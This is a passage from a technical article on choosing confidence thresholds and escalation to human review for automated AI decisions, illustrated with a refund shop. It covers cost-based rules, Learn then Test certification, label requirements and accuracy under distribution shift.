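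Suppose the second judge catches a share $q$ of the model's errors and changes none of its correct answers. A review then saves $q\,(1-p)\,C_e$ on average, and the threshold falls to $1 - C_r/(q\,C_e)$. For the shop, the threshold is 0.80 if $q$ is one half. If $q$ is below 0.1, a 5-euro review costs more than it saves on average, whatever the value of $p$.

The best evidence on shared errors comes from Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). They had Jev and three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judge essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria, and compared the verdicts with human ratings. They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded criteria. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these 84 errors (96%). If the errors had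 been independent, about 50% would have done so.

More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8%. With Perplexity's Decider in place of Jev, the three inexpensive models repeated 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 72 that came from datasets with several human raters per item, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions that nobody had written into the criteria. If so, the shop could have the same problem, because its employees also have unwritten habits and every model reads the same written policy.

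A program accepts high-confidence verdicts even when they are wrong, so the 96% figure mainly shows that a second model would be a poor check on accepted cases. The more relevant result for escalation comes from a replay in which Jev passed its less confident verdicts to a language model. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the combination was at most 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and on six of nine datasets it was less accurate. However, on seven of the nine, a combination that matched the best language model's accuracy cost less than half as much.

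### Different costs for different errors

The 50 euros used so far as the cost of every error is an average. Suppose a wrongly granted refund costs 30 euros and a wrongly refused one costs 100, because the customer may leave. The program should then grant a refund without review only if its confidence is at least 1 − 5/30 = 0.83, and refuse one without review only if its confidence is at least 0.95. It therefore grants when the probability of "grant" is at least 0.83, refuses when that probability is at most 0.05, and escalates everything in between. If no employee were available, it should grant whenever the probability exceeded 0.23, even when "refuse" was the more likely answer.

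Correct decisions can have costs too. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example with a cost of 95 for missing a disease, 15 for finding and treating it, 5 for an unnecessary intervention and 0 for leaving a healthy patient alone. If $p$ is the probability that the patient has the disease, intervening has a lower expected cost when $15p + 5(1-p) < 95p$, which is true when $p$ is above 5.9%.

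Costs may also vary from case to case. With the earlier figures of 20 euros for an error on a cheap item and 320 euros on an expensive one, the thresholds are 0.75 and 0.984. The price is available when the request arrives, so the program can calculate a threshold for each request. However, separate thresholds again need separate tests.

### Limited review capacity

The shop's threshold sends 4,000 requests a month to employees. If they can handle only 2,000, the program has to choose which requests to send. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that with two options, equally costly errors and a perfect reviewer, reviewing a case prevents $\min(p, 1-p)$ errors on average, where $p$ is the model's probability for one of the options. Under these conditions, a fixed number of reviews prevents the most errors when employees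 review the cases with $p$ closest to 0.5.

In the shop, the 2,000 requests with the lowest confidence would go to employees. The program would have to accept the model's answers on another 2,000 without review, and 82% of those answers are right. The errors would cost 18,000 euros, or 9 euros per request, while reviewing the requests would cost 10,000. It would therefore be worth paying up to 9 euros per review for overtime. Where errors differ in cost, the program should rank requests by expected loss instead of confidence. An expensive coat at 0.95, with an expected loss of 16 euros, would then be reviewed before a cheap shirt at 0.70, with an expected loss of 6 euros.

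A model trained on past reviews may find errors better than confidence does. Sinha and Pandey trained a second model on the company's logs to predict whether a reviewer would confirm an entry. With enough staff to review 20% of the entries, reviewing the entries with the lowest confidence left 36.3% of the necessary corrections unreviewed, while choosing entries by the second model's predictions left 29.1%. An organization with thousands of past reviews could try the same.

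### Rare disasters and repeated errors

The formula becomes hard to use when errors are very expensive. If an error costs 10,000 times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.9999, which is too precise for Jev's two-decimal probabilities. In Brom's test on Portuguese commands, 4 of the 728 answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.00 were wrong. At that rate, a person should check even those answers once an error costs more than 182 times as much as a review, or 910 euros in the shop.

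A low average loss can also include a rare loss that the operator couldn't survive. Suppose a firm pays 5 euros to review a case, and a certain error, which occurs on average once in 100,000 automatic decisions, would cost it 500,000 euros. The expected loss is 5 euros per decision, so acting and review are equally good under Chow's rule. But if the firm automates 6,000 decisions a month, it has about an even chance of suffering the loss within a year. If that would bankrupt it, the firm should be willing to pay more than 5 euros per decision to avoid the risk, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

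Making the error reversible often helps more. If the shop delays each automatic refusal by a day so the customer can object, and this halves the average cost of an error, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80. When an error can't be undone, as with a payment that nobody can recall or a deleted file, its cost has to include all its consequences. The same applies when a model controls a sequence of actions, because errors can compound, as Tang and Zheng warn.

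Errors may also come all at once. If the 6,000 accepted requests have independent errors at a rate of 3%, the shop can expect about 180 errors a month and will rarely see more than 210. But suppose the model makes no errors in 97% of months and, in the other 3%, misreads a changed policy and gets every accepted request wrong. The average is still 180 errors a month, or 9,000 euros, but a bad month costs 300,000 euros. Chow's rule treats the two situations the same because it adds up costs one decision at a time. A limit on how many refusals the program may issue in a day would greatly reduce the loss in a bad month, but would make little difference if errors were independent.

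### When the probability is itself uncertain

Chow's rule uses a single probability, and the shop may have good reason to doubt its estimate. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.93 for 1,000 requests a month about a new product, but the few labels available are compatible with an accuracy from 0.85 to 0.97. Cautious rules use that whole interval instead of a single value.

The best known is Γ-maximin, the worst-case rule from Porcedda's example. Accepting a request costs 3.50 euros on average if the model is right 93% of the time, but 7.50 euros if it is right only 85% of the time. Review costs 5 euros either way, so Γ-maximin sends the requests to an employee, while Chow's rule accepts them.

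In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) combine this rule with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. In the two situations above, that average is about 10,400 euros a month when errors are independent and 180,000 when they come together. One setting in their method controls how wide the set of plausible probabilities is, and another controls how large a share of cases counts as the worst. Ordinary expected cost is a special case. They argue that caution matters most for rare and costly outcomes, because estimates of small probabilities are the least reliable. In their experiments, the method avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance.

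At the other extreme, Wald's minimax rule chooses the action whose worst possible outcome costs least, however unlikely that outcome is. If the reviewer never errs, the rule sends every request with any chance of error to an employee. If the reviewer can err, the worst outcome of a review costs 55 euros, because the shop pays for both the review and the error. Acting without review costs at most 50 euros, so the rule would never send a request to an employee.

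The argument for using expected cost is that it gives the lowest total cost over many decisions when the probabilities are right. If the model really is right on 93% of the 1,000 requests, reviewing them wastes 1,500 euros a month. Its defenders would also say that uncertainty about the model's accuracy can itself be given a probability. If the accuracy is either 0.93 or 0.85, the shop should accept the requests unless it thinks the chance of 0.85 is above 37.5%. Under Γ-maximin, the shop would review them even if that chance were 1%, and a wide enough interval can justify almost any amount of review.

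The shop may have no basis for choosing between 1% and 50%, which is a reason for caution. This kind of mistake also doesn't average out, because if the model is worse on the new product, it is worse on all 1,000 requests. I would use expected cost for frequent, small and reversible errors, and a cautious rule where a single error could be ruinous or almost no labels exist.

The shop can resolve its dilemma quickly by having employees review the first 300 requests without seeing the model's answers. This will cost 1,500 euros and provide enough labels to tell an accuracy of 0.93 from one of 0.85.

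## Allowing for estimation error in the threshold

Suppose the shop commits to an accuracy target of at least 95%, measured by how often its automatic decisions match an experienced employee's. In the calibration sample of 500 requests, a threshold of 0.90 accepts 300, and the model is right on 288 of them, or 96%. That is above the target, but it comes from only 300 requests, and the commitment covers every request the program accepts from now on.

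If the true accuracy at this threshold were exactly 95%, a sample of 300 would still contain 288 or more right answers about 26% of the time. A lower confidence bound takes this into account. With $c$ right answers among $n$ accepted cases, the one-sided 95% bound is the accuracy $L$ at which a result at least this good would occur only 5% of the time:

$$P(\text{Bin}(n, L) \ge c) = 0.05$$

Here $\text{Bin}(n, L)$ is the number of right answers in $n$ independent cases, each right with probability $L$. A threshold is certified if its bound, not just its estimate, meets the target. For a 95% target, 288 right answers out of 300 are not enough, because the bound is about 93.6%. The same 96% accuracy on 2,000 cases, or 1,920 right answers, is enough because the bound rises to about 95.2%. With 300 accepted cases, at most 8 may be wrong, so even the 291 right answers in the shop's test sample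 would fall just short.

### Choosing by measured accuracy alone

The obvious method is to lower the threshold for as long as the measured accuracy stays at or above the target. In the shop's calibration sample, this gives a threshold of 0.87, where the model is right on 304 of 320 accepted requests, or exactly 95%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/320}$, or 1.2 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be 94% or 96%. Because the method stops where the estimate meets the target, the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it. Brom presents this as a rough argument rather than a proof, since neighbouring thresholds share most of their cases, but repeated trials support it.

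More labels reduce the size of the shortfall but not how often it occurs. With 32,000 accepted cases, the standard error would be only 0.12 points, but the method would still stop at the threshold where the estimate meets the target.

### Learn then Test

Learn then Test, a method by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, sets the threshold through a series of statistical tests. The shop would use it as follows.

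1. Before looking at the calibration labels, list the candidate thresholds from highest to lowest. Choose $\delta$, the acceptable risk of certifying a threshold that misses the target, here 5%.
2. At the highest threshold, count the accepted cases, $n$, and the right answers among them, $c$. If $n$ is so small that even a perfect record could not pass, skip this threshold.
3. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of at least $c$ right answers if the true accuracy were exactly the target, $\alpha$:

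$$p = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, \alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{n-k}$$

4. If $p$ is at most $\delta$, certify the threshold and move to the next lower one. If $p$ is larger, stop.
5. Use the lowest certified threshold. If there is none, send every request to an employee.

The table applies these steps to invented results from the shop's calibration sample. Each row includes the requests in the rows above it.

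| Threshold | Accepted | Right | Measured accuracy | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 0.13 | Skip, too few cases |
| 0.98 | 120 | 119 | 99.2% | 0.016 | Certify |
| 0.96 | 200 | 196 | 98.0% | 0.026 | Certify |
| 0.93 | 250 | 243 | 97.2% | 0.065 | Stop |
| 0.90 | 300 | 288 | 96.0% | 0.26 | Not tested |
| 0.87 | 320 | 304 | 95.0% | 0.57 | Not tested |

The shop would use 0.96. The fixed order keeps the total risk of certifying a threshold whose true accuracy is below the target to at most 5%, however many thresholds are on the list. Because testing stops at the first failure, the procedure can certify such a threshold only if the first one in the order with true accuracy below the target passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

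An analyst who instead tests every threshold and picks any that passes has to divide $\delta$ among them. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, do this with 200 candidates and a $\delta$ of 10%. They need 149 accepted cases without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5%, while a single test would need 45. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, found that testing in a fixed order instead of dividing $\delta$ raised coverage from 73.8% to 94.0% on commands to a voice assistant, with an error limit of 10% and the same type of bound.

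Basu's limit applies to the share of all traffic that the system accepts and gets wrong. A system that accepted a fifth of its traffic and got half of those cases wrong would meet a 10% limit. The shop's target is stricter because it limits the share of accepted cases that are wrong. Two guarantees are directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

Learn then Test guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration sample, no certified threshold misses the target (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026, *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*). The guarantee covers all certified thresholds at once, so the shop can choose the cheapest. It also holds for uncalibrated probabilities, because the test only counts right answers.

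The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and future cases come independently from the same population. It covers long-run accuracy over all accepted cases, not accuracy on any single request, group of requests or month. If long-run accuracy is 95.5% and the program accepts 4,000 requests a month, monthly accuracy will still fall below 95% in about 6% of months.

With a threshold of 0.96, the shop automates 40% of its requests, compared with 60% at the cost-based threshold of 0.90. Employees review 2,000 more requests a month, which costs 10,000 euros. At the measured rates, this avoids 160 errors that would have cost 8,000 euros, so keeping the commitment costs the shop a net 2,000 euros a month.

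A larger sample could remove that cost. With 2,000 labelled requests at or above 0.90 and the same measured rates, Learn then Test would certify 0.90. Those labels would cost 10,000 euros, which the shop would recover in five months. But the shop should choose the sample size before the first test. Adding labels after a failed test and testing again gives a bad threshold a second chance to pass, so the total risk can exceed 5%.

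### The Beta rule

A Bayesian alternative starts by assuming that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After $c$ right answers in $n$ accepted cases, the accuracy has a $\text{Beta}(c+1,\, n-c+1)$ distribution. The rule computes the lower bound that the accuracy exceeds with 95% probability and keeps the lowest threshold at which this bound meets the target. For 288 right answers in 300 accepted cases, the bound is again about 93.6%.

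Brom shows that this Beta rule differs from Learn then Test in exactly two ways. The starting assumption has the same effect as one extra right answer, which hardly matters. The order of testing matters more, because the Beta rule tests every candidate and can keep a low threshold even if a higher one failed. If 292 of the 300 requests at 0.90 had been right, the Beta rule would have chosen 0.90, but Learn then Test would still have stopped at 0.93.

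Examining every threshold instead of stopping at the first failure often allows more automation, but it removes the guarantee, since a bad threshold anywhere on the list can pass by luck. An operator can detect this danger by running the Beta rule both ways on the same sample and comparing the thresholds chosen. In most of Brom's settings, choosing different thresholds did little harm. In the three exceptions, the lower threshold increased coverage by at least 10 percentage points, and accuracy fell below the target in 17% to 98% of the trials where the two versions disagreed.

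### How many labels a target needs

A perfect record gives the smallest sample that can certify anything. If the true accuracy is exactly $\alpha$, the chance of $n$ right answers in a row is $\alpha^n$. This has to be at most 5%, so

$$\alpha^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln \alpha}.$$

| Accuracy target | Accepted cases needed with no error | With one error | Cost to the shop with no error, euros |
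|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 295 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 1,495 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 14,975 |

The Beta rule needs one fewer case in each row. Lonkar derives the same formula to show that observing no errors never proves the error rate is zero. After $n$ cases without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is still 1% after 299 cases.

These numbers are minimums, and a shop that collects only that many labels will probably fail the test even if its model is good enough. A model that is right on 97% of accepted cases has a 17% chance of getting 59 in a row right. Its chance of passing is about 45% on 300 accepted cases, where the test allows 8 errors, and about 94% on 1,000, where the test allows 38. The closer the model's true accuracy is to the target, the more labels the shop needs.

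The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template may all contain the same error, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. In the shop, 50 complaints about one faulty batch of shoes may provide little more evidence than one complaint. *ThinkJev* (2026) therefore counts groups of decisions rather than single decisions, and needs about 300 accepted groups without an error for an error limit of 1%. At that limit, Learn then Test certified nothing for Qwen3.5-27B, one of the paper's models. At a limit of 5%, the model could decide 24.5% of test cases without review, with an error rate of 3.9%.

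### Testing the rules in repeated trials

An operator never learns the true accuracy over all future cases, so Brom built trials in which it is known. A set of labelled items, 2,000 in the main experiments, represents the whole population. A program randomly draws a calibration sample from the set, typically 1,000 items, and uses each rule to set a threshold from that sample. It then calculates the accuracy of the accepted cases in the whole set, and repeats this 2,000 to 10,000 times. A rule fails if accuracy falls below the target in clearly more than 5% of the draws.

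Brom ran 190 such evaluations with different models, tasks, languages and targets. Choosing the threshold by measured accuracy failed in 147 of them, while Learn then Test failed in none. The Beta rule failed in one, with a rate of 5.5%, and six more were too close to tell whether it had failed.

| Model | Evaluations | Draws below target: measured accuracy / Beta / Learn then Test | Cases accepted per 1,000: measured accuracy / Beta / Learn then Test |
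|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 29.0% / 1.5% / 1.2% | 659 / 494 / 478 |
| Laya as released | 82 | 47.7% / 2.7% / 1.0% | 277 / 162 / 89 |
| Laya, trained further | 90 | 32.1% / 2.4% / 1.7% | 737 / 686 / 652 |

Certification reduces coverage more for weaker models. Learn then Test accepted about a quarter fewer cases than the uncertified method for Jev, but two thirds fewer for Laya as released. Its record is perfect partly because a draw in which it certifies nothing counts as a success. The trials took their calibration and test cases from the same set, so they can't show what happens when live cases differ from the calibration sample.

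Certifying a threshold means accepting fewer answers, and the loss grows steeply with the target. On Portuguese voice commands, Learn then Test accepted 974 of every 1,000 of Jev's answers at a target of 95%, compared with 993 for the uncertified method. At 99%, it accepted 338, compared with 848. Jev's rounding explains much of this. About three quarters of its answers on these commands had a probability of exactly 1.00, so if that group doesn't pass the test, there is no higher threshold to try.

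Brom also calculated how many extra reviews the Beta rule required, compared with the uncertified method, to avoid one error. At a 99% target, it required about 14 for the further-trained Laya and 78 to 92 for Jev. At the shop's prices, avoiding an error would cost 70 euros for Laya and at least 390 for Jev, while an error costs 50. The shop would therefore lose money by adopting a 99% target and would need a reason other than cost to do so.

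Other studies from 2026 found the same pattern. Messoudi and Mansar studied systems that can't refer a decision to a person, such as a filter that must either let a prompt through or block it. They limited the share of harmful prompts among those let through, and set similar limits for other tasks. Combining 47 pairs of models and datasets with six limits from 5% to 50% gave 282 settings. They excluded settings in which a method found no threshold or let nothing through in the test.

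| How the threshold was chosen | Settings with a result | Over the limit | Largest excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the model's probability | 250 | 42.0% | 73.3 |
| By the measured error rate | 209 | 51.7% | 8.6 |
| Learn then Test, $\delta$ = 10% | 153 | 7.8% | 3.5 |

Choosing the threshold by the measured error rate exceeded the limit most often, but the average excess was only 1.2 percentage points. Trusting the model's probabilities was riskier because they weren't checked against the outcomes. Learn then Test certified no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings. At the 5% limit, it certified one for only 10 of the 47 pairs.

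Certification can also make the threshold less cautious. On one set of prompts with a limit of 15%, trusting Messoudi and Mansar's probabilities from Jev let through 68.7% of the harmless prompts, and 3.3% of everything let through was harmful. Because the limit left room for a looser threshold, Learn then Test let through 96.8% of the harmless prompts, with a harmful share of 12.8%.

Zhou and Wang simulated detectors with 200 calibration cases. At an error limit of 5%, the uncertified method exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Thresholds certified with an exact binomial bound never exceeded it, but they accepted fewer than 1% of cases. When the limit was 10% and errors were rarest, they accepted 54.5%. Real detectors of faulty machine sounds ranked cases poorly (AUROC of at most 0.65), and certified thresholds accepted almost no cases even at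 a limit of 20%. No statistical method can find a reliable group of cases if the model's confidence doesn't distinguish reliable cases from unreliable ones.

### Separate thresholds run out of labels

The shop might prefer separate thresholds for "grant" and "refuse", because wrongly granting and wrongly refusing have different consequences. If it also wants separate thresholds for each of the four groups it tests, it needs eight. At a target of 95%, each threshold needs at least 59 accepted cases without an error, or 472 in total. If the shop wants 95% confidence in all eight at once, it has to test each with a $\delta$ of 0.625%, which raises the minimum to 99 cases each, or 792 in total. With a realistic number of errors, it would need several times as many.

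With more classes, there are soon too few labels for each one. In Brom's voice commands, the models chose among 59 kinds of request, which left about 17 calibration items for each. At a target of 99%, separate thresholds based on measured accuracy missed the target in 34% to 85% of trials, and the Beta rule accepted nothing. Basu had only eight kinds of command, but just one, calendar questions, had enough labels for a guarantee, with 167. The other seven had between 32 and 78 each.

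Basu recommends a single guarantee for all cases and monitoring each class without a formal guarantee. This keeps the number of labels manageable, but a good overall figure can hide poor results in one group, as it did with the Portuguese requests earlier. The shop's earlier plan, which collects extra labels for a few groups and leaves gift cards to employees, is a workable compromise.

### The limit set by the input

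The model cannot meet some targets, however many labels the shop collects. Suppose 100 customers report an empty parcel in the same words, and their order records look alike. Employees, who can also see what each parcel weighed in transit, grant 60 of the requests and refuse 40. The model's input is the same for all 100 requests, so it has to give them all the same answer and can be right on at most 60.

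Brom proves the general result. For an input $x$, let $m(x)$ be the probability that the most likely answer is correct, given everything in that input. If $S$ is the set of inputs that the program accepts, then for any model and any way of choosing $S$,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid X \in S) \le \mathbb{E}[\,m(X) \mid X \in S\,].$$

Accuracy on the accepted cases can't exceed the average of $m$ over those cases. A better model may come closer to this limit, and a better threshold may select inputs where $m$ is high. But if $m$ never exceeds 0.60, no threshold can achieve 95% accuracy.

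Brom may have reached such a ceiling when models rated the truth of political claims on a six-level scale from the text of the claim alone. No rule, certified or uncertified, accepted any claim at a target of 90%. Even on each model's 20 most confident ratings, Jev was right 45% of the time and the further-trained versions of Laya 60% to 65%. However, nobody can observe the ceiling directly, and low accuracy could also mean that the models used the text badly. Averaging the models' probabilities helped a little, raising accuracy on the 100 most confident claims to 67%, from 50% for Jev and 60% for Laya.

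Only more information or an easier question can raise the ceiling. In Brom's test, adding the speaker's past record made no detectable difference to accuracy. Asking only whether a claim was on the true or the false side of the scale helped much more. The models were then right on 95% to 97% of their 100 most confident answers, enough to automate about a tenth of the claims at a target of 90%. This helps only someone who doesn't need the exact rating.

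For its empty parcels, the shop can add the weight records to the model's input. To find out whether missing information is the problem, it can ask an experienced employee to decide some requests using only the message and order record. If the employee does no better than the model, adding information will probably help more than improving the model.

### When equally accurate models disagree

A bound on accepted-case accuracy doesn't limit the error in the probability of any single request. Suppose the shop trains five small classifiers on its employees' past decisions, using the same data but different random starting points. All five are equally accurate overall. For two requests, they give these probabilities of "grant":

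| Request | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes, wrong size | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.964 |
| Lamp, damaged plug | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.964 |

If the shop had trained only one model, chance would have determined whether the lamp request got 0.99 or 0.86, and therefore whether an employee reviewed it at a threshold of 0.90. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. Averaging the models' estimates hides the difference between the two requests, but the program could escalate any request for which at least one estimate is below the threshold. It would then accept the shoes and send the lamp to an employee.

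Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) develop a more refined test in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. They average the predictions of several equally good models and measure how far the average is from the decision threshold. They also make small changes to each model's internal representation of a case and measure how much its prediction changes. A person reviews the case if the average is too close to the threshold or the predictions are too unstable.

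In experiments with language models trained for classification, checking several models left far fewer wrong predictions unreviewed than checking a single model, and increased the number of reviews only moderately. The check selected nearly the same cases for review with a fairly small number of models as with a much larger collection. This matters because the choice of cases should not depend on which few models the operator happened to train.

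Agreement is still weak evidence that an answer is right. Banerjee and colleagues stress that models can agree and all be wrong. Models trained on the same labels will share any mistakes in those labels. If the parcel weights are missing from the file, all five classifiers may confidently grant the same false claims. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to escalate a case, but agreement should not lower the threshold for accepting one.

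An operator who uses Jev can't retrain it, but could check its outputs against another decision model's. This would probably catch fewer mistakes than one would expect from the number of models, because other models repeated most of Jev's confident errors in Rao and Callison-Burch's test. Any such check also changes which cases the program accepts, so the shop has to settle the details of the check before running Learn then Test on the cases that pass both the check and the threshold.

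## Checking whether the guarantee holds in use

The shop certified its threshold of 0.96 on 500 requests from one recent month. The guarantee extends to later requests only if they are exchangeable with those 500, meaning that swapping an old request with a new one would not change the joint distribution of the data. This holds when all the requests are random draws from one stable population, but not when the returns policy changes between the old requests and the new ones, because the same message may then have a different right answer.

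Learn then Test limits the risk of a lucky sample but doesn't protect against later changes in accuracy. If the model was right on 98% of accepted requests in March but only 93% in April, the shop misses its 95% target in April even though the March test result was correct. More labels from March would only have measured March's accuracy more precisely.

Overall accuracy can fall even if the model handles every type of request as well as before. In the earlier example, 5% of accepted requests were in Portuguese. The model was right on 80% of those and 97.9% of the others. If the shop advertises in Portugal and the Portuguese share passes about 16%, overall accuracy drops below 95%.

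*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) tested a change of this kind, with a 5% limit on disagreement among accepted cases. It kept the thresholds fixed and varied the share of cases that belonged in the "reject" class from 5% to 50%. With one certificate for both classes, the worst of eleven models exceeded the limit at every share, with disagreement as high as 9.5%. With a separate certificate for each class, no model's disagreement rose above 3.9%. Separate certificates protect the operator only while the model handles each class as it did before.

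When the kind of change is unknown, the new inputs alone can't restore a guarantee, according to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026). The operator also needs labels from the new traffic.

### Fresh items and typing errors

Brom also took the thresholds from the repeated trials and checked them on about 3,000 Portuguese and 3,000 English voice commands from the same dataset, none of which were among the original 2,000. In four of six cases, certified thresholds missed the target in no more than 3.8% of trials, as they should.

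In the other two cases, even Learn then Test failed. A version of Laya trained on such commands was right on 97.5% of the old items and 96.5% of the new ones. Thresholds certified for a 99% target missed it in 30% of trials. The training data may have contained near copies of the old items, which would have made those items too easy. The English version of Laya was about as accurate on the new items as on the old, but its confidence ranked them differently. Its thresholds missed a 95% target in 6.1% of trials, slightly more than the 5% allowed.

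Ordinary typing did more damage. Brom chose thresholds for a 95% target on clean commands, then tested them on commands with typing errors in a tenth of the words, some neighbouring words swapped, and no capitals, punctuation or accents. The table shows results for the Beta rule, and Learn then Test did no better.

| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Trials below target, clean | Trials below target, noisy |
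|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya trained further, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya trained further, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

Jev's accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point, yet it usually missed the target in English. It probably did worse in English than in Portuguese because its English accuracy was high enough for the threshold to accept almost everything, so few of the new errors were sent to a person for review. On news headlines, typing errors lowered Jev's accuracy by half a point, which is too little to detect reliably, but it still missed a 90% target in half of the trials.

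Training can prepare a model for such noise. When Brom altered half of Laya's training commands in this way, accuracy on noisy Portuguese commands rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, with no detectable loss on clean ones.

Tests with altered inputs can also show that a model relies on the wrong features. Brom trained Laya to tell fake from real news in Portuguese, and it was right on about 98% of held-out texts. Removing the punctuation lowered its accuracy by 34 points. The fake texts in this collection contained more exclamation marks and quotation marks, and the model had learned to rely on them. Held-out texts from the same collection differ in the same way, so testing on them could not have exposed the problem.

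### One threshold in 51 other languages

The same commands exist in 52 languages and regional variants. Brom set Jev's threshold on English commands for a 95% accuracy target, then applied that threshold to the other 51. The target held in eight: French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Swedish and Vietnamese. In the other 43, accuracy fell below 95% in 31% to 100% of the trials.

Yet Jev's calibration error was at most 0.030 in every language. A hypothetical model that is perfectly calibrated and gives only two confidences, 0.99 and 0.70, shows how this is possible.

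| | Share of cases at 0.99 | Share of cases at 0.70 | Accuracy over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 10% | 96.1% |
| Another language | 80% | 20% | 93.2% |

In English, a threshold of 0.70 accepts every case and still meets the 95% accuracy target. In the other language, the same threshold also accepts every case, but accuracy is 93.2%, which misses the target. The calibration error is zero in both languages. The model's probability estimates are correctly lower in the second language, but the threshold is too low to exclude any cases.

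Jev's results follow the same arithmetic. Its English threshold accepted more than 99% of commands, and 96.2% of those were right. That is 1.2 percentage points above the 95% target, a margin Brom calls the slack. The target held in every language where Jev's accuracy was at most 1.1 points below English, and failed in every language where the gap was 1.2 points or more.

A threshold of 0.95 would have met the target in both imaginary languages, because a calibrated model is right at least 95% of the time at every confidence level above that threshold. The operator would have reviewed twice as many cases in the second language. Calibration also means that a threshold set by Chow's rule would still give the lowest expected loss there. Both conclusions depend on the model being calibrated at each confidence level, which a low average error doesn't guarantee.

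Calibrating separately in each language helps, but weak models then accept very few commands. For Laya as released, thresholds chosen by measured accuracy met the 95% target in 3 of the 51 languages, while those chosen by Learn then Test met it in 35. The median number of accepted commands per 1,000 fell from 257 to 45. These counts are rough because Brom checked each language on a single set of 1,000 commands, of which the program accepted few.

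### Why confidence gives little warning

A model may not become less confident on unfamiliar cases, so a confidence threshold may fail to send them to a person. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on models that analyse images of the Earth. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers raised the accuracy of the rest. As the images became more corrupted, this gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative.

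*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. Its certified system, which had an error limit of 10%, still answered about 60% of these cases. The shop would face the same situation if customers began asking for exchanges and the program could only grant or refuse a refund.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 13.8% of deliberately manipulated requests led to a wrong automatic action at a threshold of 0.8, although Jev had answered the original requests correctly and confidently.

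### Repairing the system after a change

If the cases do change, the operator can retrain the model, correct its probabilities or choose a new threshold. Brom compared these repairs in an experiment whose main claim and criteria were fixed in advance. A version of Laya processed streams of 9,000 voice commands with a target of 95%. Somewhere between the 3,000th and the 5,000th command, one of three things changed:

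- Commands on five subjects that had been absent from the training data began to arrive.
- The language switched from Portuguese to English.
- Two pairs of labels swapped meanings, so the same command now had a different right answer.

The system received the correct label for every escalated command and for a random 5% of the accepted ones. The table gives the average loss per command, in reviews, counting each error as ten reviews, each label as one, and retraining as zero. It also gives the share of 500-command windows after the change in which accuracy on accepted commands was below 95%.

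| Repair | New subjects: cost / windows below target | New language: cost / windows below target | Swapped labels: cost / windows below target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 / 94% | 0.43 / 3% | 0.88 / 96% |
| Retrain when the checks show a missed target | 0.76 / 86% | 0.40 / 0% | 0.83 / 93% |
| Retrain every 3,000 commands | 0.72 / 83% | 0.47 / 26% | 0.81 / 62% |
| Recalibrate in every window | 0.74 / 57% | 0.41 / 0% | 0.78 / 38% |
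| Choose a new threshold in every window | 0.67 / 37% | 0.41 / 0% | 0.77 / 21% |

The claim under test was about the second row, a method that retrained the model only when the checked commands made it almost certain that accuracy had fallen below the target. Brom had specified that this method should cost less than retraining every 3,000 commands, the best alternative from a pilot phase, in at least two of the three changes. It cost less in only one, the new language, which hardly affected the model's accuracy. There the method avoided needless retraining, while retraining on a schedule was worse than doing nothing.

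When the change did harm the model, the method reacted too late. It had only about 25 checked commands per window and required 99% certainty. The first retraining typically came about 1,900 commands after the new subjects appeared and 2,800 after the labels swapped. At the shop's volume, that would mean roughly six days of unnoticed errors in the first case and eight in the second.

Of the repairs in the table, choosing a new threshold in every window with Learn then Test met the target most often. It sent many more commands to people than the retraining method did, using 302 labels per 1,000 commands after the new subjects appeared (versus 110) and 572 after the labels swapped (versus 133). It still had the lowest cost after both harmful changes because it avoided so many errors. This is weaker evidence than the failed claim, since Brom singled out the method only after seeing the data,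 and it had come last in the pilot phase.

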